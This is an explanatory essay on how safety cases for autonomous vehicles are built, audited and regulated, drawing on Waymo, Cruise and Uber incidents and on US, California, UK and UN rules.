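A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the robotaxi service is acceptably safe", and divides it into narrower claims until tests, analyses or records can support each one directly. The argument explains why the evidence supports the narrow claims and why these together establish the broad one. Hazard analysis is a good source of claims because every unsafe control action it identifies can become a claim that the action does not happen.

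One such claim is "the car does not move while a person is beneath it", which was false of Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco. If the developer's rule is that a car stays still after a collision until a human has looked, the branch under this claim might read as follows:

| Narrower claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car stops after any contact that might involve a person | Staged impacts with dummies, including some that the software cannot classify | A recorded impact with a person that the software registered as something else |
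| 2. It stays still until a remote agent releases it | Tests in which the answer comes late or the connection fails | Another rule, such as clearing the lane, that overrides the wait |
| 3. The agent can see everywhere a person could be | Measurements of what the cameras show around and under the car | A blind area big enough to hide a child |
| 4. Agents do not release the car while someone is there | Agents' error rate on test scenes mixed into their normal work | More wrong releases than the case allows |

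If all four claims are true, the car cannot drive over a person it has just hit. But a child who crawls under a parked robotaxi causes no collision, so the broad claim could be false even if all four are true. Engineers use the term "defeater" for anything that undermines a claim or the reasoning behind it. The author would have to answer this defeater with a fifth claim, that the car checks underneath itself before it leaves any stop.

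Claim 4 needs a number, since no agent is perfect. ISO 21448 separates the acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is acceptable, from the validation target, a value that the developer has to reach in order to argue that the criterion holds. Suppose the criterion is that a car that has hit someone goes on to drive over that person in at most 1 of 10,000 such collisions. If 1 collision in 20 leaves a person beneath the car, agents may wrongly release the car in at most 1 of 500 of those cases:

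1/20 × 1/500 = 1/10,000

To show this with 95 percent confidence, agents would have to judge about 1,500 scenes with a person beneath the car without a mistake (−ln(0.05) × 500 ≈ 1,500). Views of one dummy in one position would be much weaker evidence than 1,500 different scenes. The figure of 1 in 20 would need separate evidence.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for safety cases for autonomous products. Koopman was one of its main authors. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a draft of the standard, which lists claims that a manufacturer should support but does not prescribe the tests. To support the claim that a car perceives its surroundings acceptably, the manufacturer has to give at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it detects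 that do not exist).

Neither rate would have exposed the problem in Tempe, because Elaine Herzberg would have counted as a correctly detected object. The draft allowed manufacturers to add other metrics, and a careful manufacturer would have added one that compared people's predicted paths with their actual paths.

The standard also sets no pass mark for safety, as *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes. It defines a system as "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that whoever writes the case therefore decides what "safe" means. The standard partly makes up for this with long lists of topics to consider, including exceptional conditions on the road. A writer can still set a lenient target, but has less excuse for overlooking a topic.

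UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are in service. For the branch above, an indicator could be the number of times a car moves after a contact without waiting for an agent to release it, with a threshold of zero. This would count harmless cases too, so it could warn the developer before anyone is hurt, which an injury count cannot do. If someone is beneath the car in 1 of 100 premature moves, the developer would get about 100 warnings for every person run over.

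In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out that the published examples often leave out how an indicator contributes to safety. They propose a second layer of indicators to monitor whether the first works as expected. A developer could check, for example, how often police or passengers report a contact that the car never logged.

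An indicator protects people only if the developer acts on it. Waymo's own monitoring caught the school bus violation of September 2025, but its cars kept driving for the six weeks before the fix began. A safety case should therefore state in advance what the company will do when an indicator crosses its threshold, such as keeping cars off certain streets until the company has found the cause.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

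Waymo employees describe the company's safety case method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). The top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. Nobody can measure that directly, so Waymo replaces the phrase with acceptance criteria for three classes of hazard: architectural, behavioural and in-service operational. A failed brake controller would presumably be an architectural hazard, driving past a school bus a behavioural one, and a remote agent's wrong answer an in-service operational one.

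Waymo's criteria for behavioural hazards account for the severity of the potential harm, the car's role in a conflict, the driving skill required and whether the driving system is fully working. They also distinguish levels of aggregation, because good overall results can hide problems like the one with Austin's school buses.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes how the company applies the method. Before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle, Waymo assesses the change against twelve criteria. The criteria cover whether the system meets its requirements and performs well in the intended places, whether Waymo has dealt with known risks, and whether its monitoring can find new ones. Two internal bodies, a steering committee and a Safety Board, help judge whether the remaining risk is within targets set beforehand. Waymo then checks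 its predictions against crash data. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a similar loop, in which Waymo uses monitoring after deployment to test the metrics on which it based its approval.

Two months after *Safe to Deploy* appeared, Waymo released the software that sent cars past school buses. Either the review missed the conflict between the new predictions and the older rule about priority vehicles, or Waymo had not classed the change as safety-relevant. The same review may have stopped worse releases, so this one failure does not make the criteria worthless. But outsiders have little evidence to judge them by. Favarò and colleagues call their paper "a methods paper, not a results paper", so it cannot show that any particular release met the criteria.

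### What the auditors examined

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programmes. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read its policies for safety cases, including how staff write claims and choose evidence, and interviewed employees to check that they followed the policies. They also spent several days observing the remote assistance operation and reviewed its training. They concluded that the safety case programme met ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases, and that both programmes followed the best practices of AVSC, an industry consortium.

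All of this concerns procedures, and nothing in Waymo's summary indicates that the auditors tested the driving software, recalculated its results or judged whether the safety case's top claim is true. An audit of procedures is still useful, because a company can have sensible rules and ignore them, as Uber did with some of its own. But a company that follows its procedures carefully can still reach a wrong conclusion.

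Waymo announced the result of the audit of its remote assistance programme in November 2025. Two months later, a remote agent's wrong answer sent one of its cars past a school bus. A single mistake among many answers does not prove the auditors wrong. But they checked the programme against recommended practice, which does not measure how often agents are wrong about school buses, and a safety case would need that error rate.

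### The framework Uber published

Uber's self-driving unit published a safety case framework in 2019, the year after its car killed Herzberg. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a framework, apparently this one, as the product of a developer's review of its own approach after an accident. Its top claim was that the company's self-driving vehicles were acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims supported it:

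- **Proficient:** the car drives safely when everything is working.
- **Fail-safe:** it remains safe when something breaks.
- **Continuously improving:** the company finds problems and corrects them.
- **Resilient:** the car is safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- **Trustworthy:** the company gives the public and regulators reason to believe the other four.

The third and fifth claims are about the company as much as the car, which fits the NTSB's findings about Uber's safety culture. Waymo's 2023 paper starts from hazards and criteria instead. It covers only service without a human driver, so it excludes supervised test cars like the one in Tempe. Waymo covers testing in a separate publication.

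Reviewers could have used Uber's framework to find the weaknesses in its test car, but only if they looked under the right heading. They would have missed the lost tracking history under "fail-safe", because nothing had broken. It belonged under "proficient", where someone would have had to claim that the software predicts the paths of people who cross between intersections, and then find evidence for that claim. The framework was a template of claims, so publishing it did not show that any Uber car met them. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, before deploying a driverless car, and Aurora later organised its own framework under the same five headings.

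### Whether a company can judge its own argument

Nancy Leveson has long warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, whereas hazard analysis starts from how it could do harm. This happened with a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that, despite the involvement of an independent adviser, the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case missed the critical fire hazard, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

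Favarò and colleagues acknowledge Leveson's concern and reply that publishing the method invites criticism and helps counter the suspicion that only favourable information gets into the case. This answers only part of the objection, because critics can find a gap in a published argument, such as the child under the parked car, but not a faulty test result in evidence that the company keeps to itself.

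Waymo told the US government in 2021 that regulation should begin with developers certifying their own safety cases, as the first phase of a longer plan. It can reasonably say that its engineers understand the system better than any official does, which is why a company has to write its own safety case. But those engineers would also have to delay a release if they found a serious reason to doubt the case, so someone who loses nothing by a delay should be able to reject it.

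Whoever reviews a safety case has to see the evidence behind it. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of that evidence private, since it can reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that when companies objected to California's plan to let outside experts help review safety cases, the state answered that contracts would keep the material confidential. A confidential review does not let the public check the argument, but it is much stronger than an audit of procedures alone.

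Even an unbiased safety case does not replace crash statistics, because each provides evidence the other lacks. Waymo's record over 271.3 million miles shows that its cars injure fewer people than average drivers do, but it contains almost no information about what happens when someone is trapped under a car. A safety case can cover that situation, and can cover new software before it has driven a mile. Crash statistics can in turn refute a safety case, however well argued, as they would if Waymo predicted one serious crash in a quarter and had six.

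### Who has to prove what to whom

Regulators differ over whether anyone outside the company must accept its argument before the cars drive.

| Rules | Who decides before deployment | What the company must show | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The manufacturer | The vehicle meets federal vehicle standards or has an exemption | It reports crashes and defects; NHTSA can investigate and order a recall |
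| California | The DMV | Testing and a safety case satisfy the DMV that there is no unreasonable risk | It reports crashes, failures and stranded cars; the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The transport secretary | The car can drive itself safely and legally | The government monitors safety, investigates incidents and can withdraw authorisation |
| UN regulation | A national approval authority | The system is at least as safe as an attentive, competent human driver | It monitors its cars and reports problems |

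**US federal law.** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards unless NHTSA grants an exemption, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how well software drives. NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments for nearly a decade, but it does not approve or comment on them, and according to Covington they tend to be high-level descriptions. NHTSA therefore has to prove there is a defect, after the cars are on the road, before it can order a recall. It is now trying to do so with Waymo and the school buses.

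Federal rules for automated cars may change. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA sent a proposed rule to the White House for review in May 2026, as part of a programme to update vehicle standards and exemptions for these cars. Most of that programme adapts existing requirements to cars without a driver, so it will not necessarily lead federal regulators to examine safety cases.

California shifts the burden of proof to the company. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, a company must test its system enough to satisfy the DMV that it does not pose "an unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", so the DMV has wide discretion. The company signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. It must also submit a comprehensive description of its safety case, rather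 than the whole case, though the DMV can request more.

The decision to allow deployment depends mainly on the safety case, because the required test mileage is too short to show whether the cars are safe. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a company needs 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can deploy an ordinary car. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet that crashed at that rate would have a 69 percent chance of driving 100,000 miles without an injury crash, and a fleet that crashed at five times that rate would still have a 15 percent chance.

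California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists 14 elements for the safety case. Under one of them, "post crash vehicle response", the company has to describe how it reports the crash, supports the people involved and collects data. The text does not specifically require it to explain how the car establishes that nobody is underneath before moving. Another provision requires a company to describe how its car stops safely after a system failure, including by moving out of the traffic lanes where practicable. That is sensible for a breakdown, but Cruise's car dragged the woman in San Francisco while its software was moving it out of the lane. A good reviewer would ask how the car distinguishes a breakdown from a crash like that one.

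Seven kinds of change require new approval from the California DMV, including a new area, a new type of road, a new vehicle model and an increase in top speed of more than 15 mph. New software is not on the list. An update like the one that sent Waymo's cars past school buses could therefore go to the whole California fleet without prior DMV approval, as long as it made none of the seven changes.

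The DMV has broader powers after deployment. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and Covington reports that the company has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, hours or area, and can immediately suspend a permit if the company misrepresents safety information. It can also immediately suspend cars under an open federal recall of their driving system. This could discourage companies from announcing recalls promptly, but suspension is discretionary, so the DMV can spare a company that reports a problem and fixes it quickly. The rules may not last, as Covington reports that the Teamsters union has promised to sue and that some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

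The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires approval in advance. The transport secretary authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and judges this against a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the car drives. A car with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator.

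The Act makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A company that left out of its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian, as Cruise did, would risk prosecution. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and to allow small pilot services under separate permits from spring 2026.

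A UN vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It takes effect in late July, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have a safety case, credible tests and a safety management system, which is an organised way to find and control risks throughout a product's life. *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that independent auditors must check this management system.

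According to a UN meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, the draft rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. This avoids a fixed test that engineers could tune their software to pass, but two national authorities could disagree about the same safety case. Approval under the UN regulation does not automatically allow a car onto public roads, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out. The United States supports the framework but does not use the UN approval system, so a parallel technical regulation would affect manufacturers there only if NHTSA wrote it into American rules.

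The UN standard of an attentive and competent driver is stricter than a comparison with average drivers. It is also open to dispute. Waymo's model of an attentive driver covers reaction time but not the choice of speed, so an authority that accepted the model alone would test for attention but not competence.

### The ambulance in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told a council meeting that about eight minutes after that call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route, according to The Austin Chronicle.

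The car was on its way to pick up a passenger. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin 6th Street shooting*) that the car had identified a blocked road, begun a U-turn and yielded when an ambulance appeared halfway through. Each step is reasonable alone, but a car that yields by stopping across a street blocks the way. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026), an officer spoke to Waymo through the car's speaker system, and the car then moved into a parking garage. The ambulance service said the delay did not significantly affect patients.

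TÜV SÜD had reviewed Waymo's programme for emergency services 15 months earlier. Besides procedures, the review included closed-course tests of whether the car could follow an officer's instructions and handle an active accident scene, according to a Waymo statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). Passing those tests did not show that a car halfway through a turn would leave room for an ambulance.

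The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) reported that new state rules in Texas had not yet taken effect. California's emergency provisions, in force since 1 July, address the hazard of driverless cars obstructing emergency responders. Officials can send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars, and within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Officials at the scene must also be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds, and those staff must be able to stop the car, move it as directed or let an official move it.

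In Austin, the two-minute limit would have expired before the car blocked the street only if an official had sent the closure message within about six minutes of the first call. A message that early might have kept the Waymo away. A later one would have been riskier, because cars already inside the area would have had to find a way out, perhaps by making more U-turns in narrow streets. The 30-second rule would then have mattered more, although it limits only how long an officer waits for an answer and sets no deadline for moving the car.

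Remote staff who can move a car on an officer's order also need to know when to refuse. Emergency responders in Austin needed a Waymo moved, but those in San Francisco asked Cruise to keep its car still because a woman was trapped beneath it. A safety case for emergency access would therefore have to show that the car will not move while someone is under it, even if staff receive an urgent instruction to clear the road.
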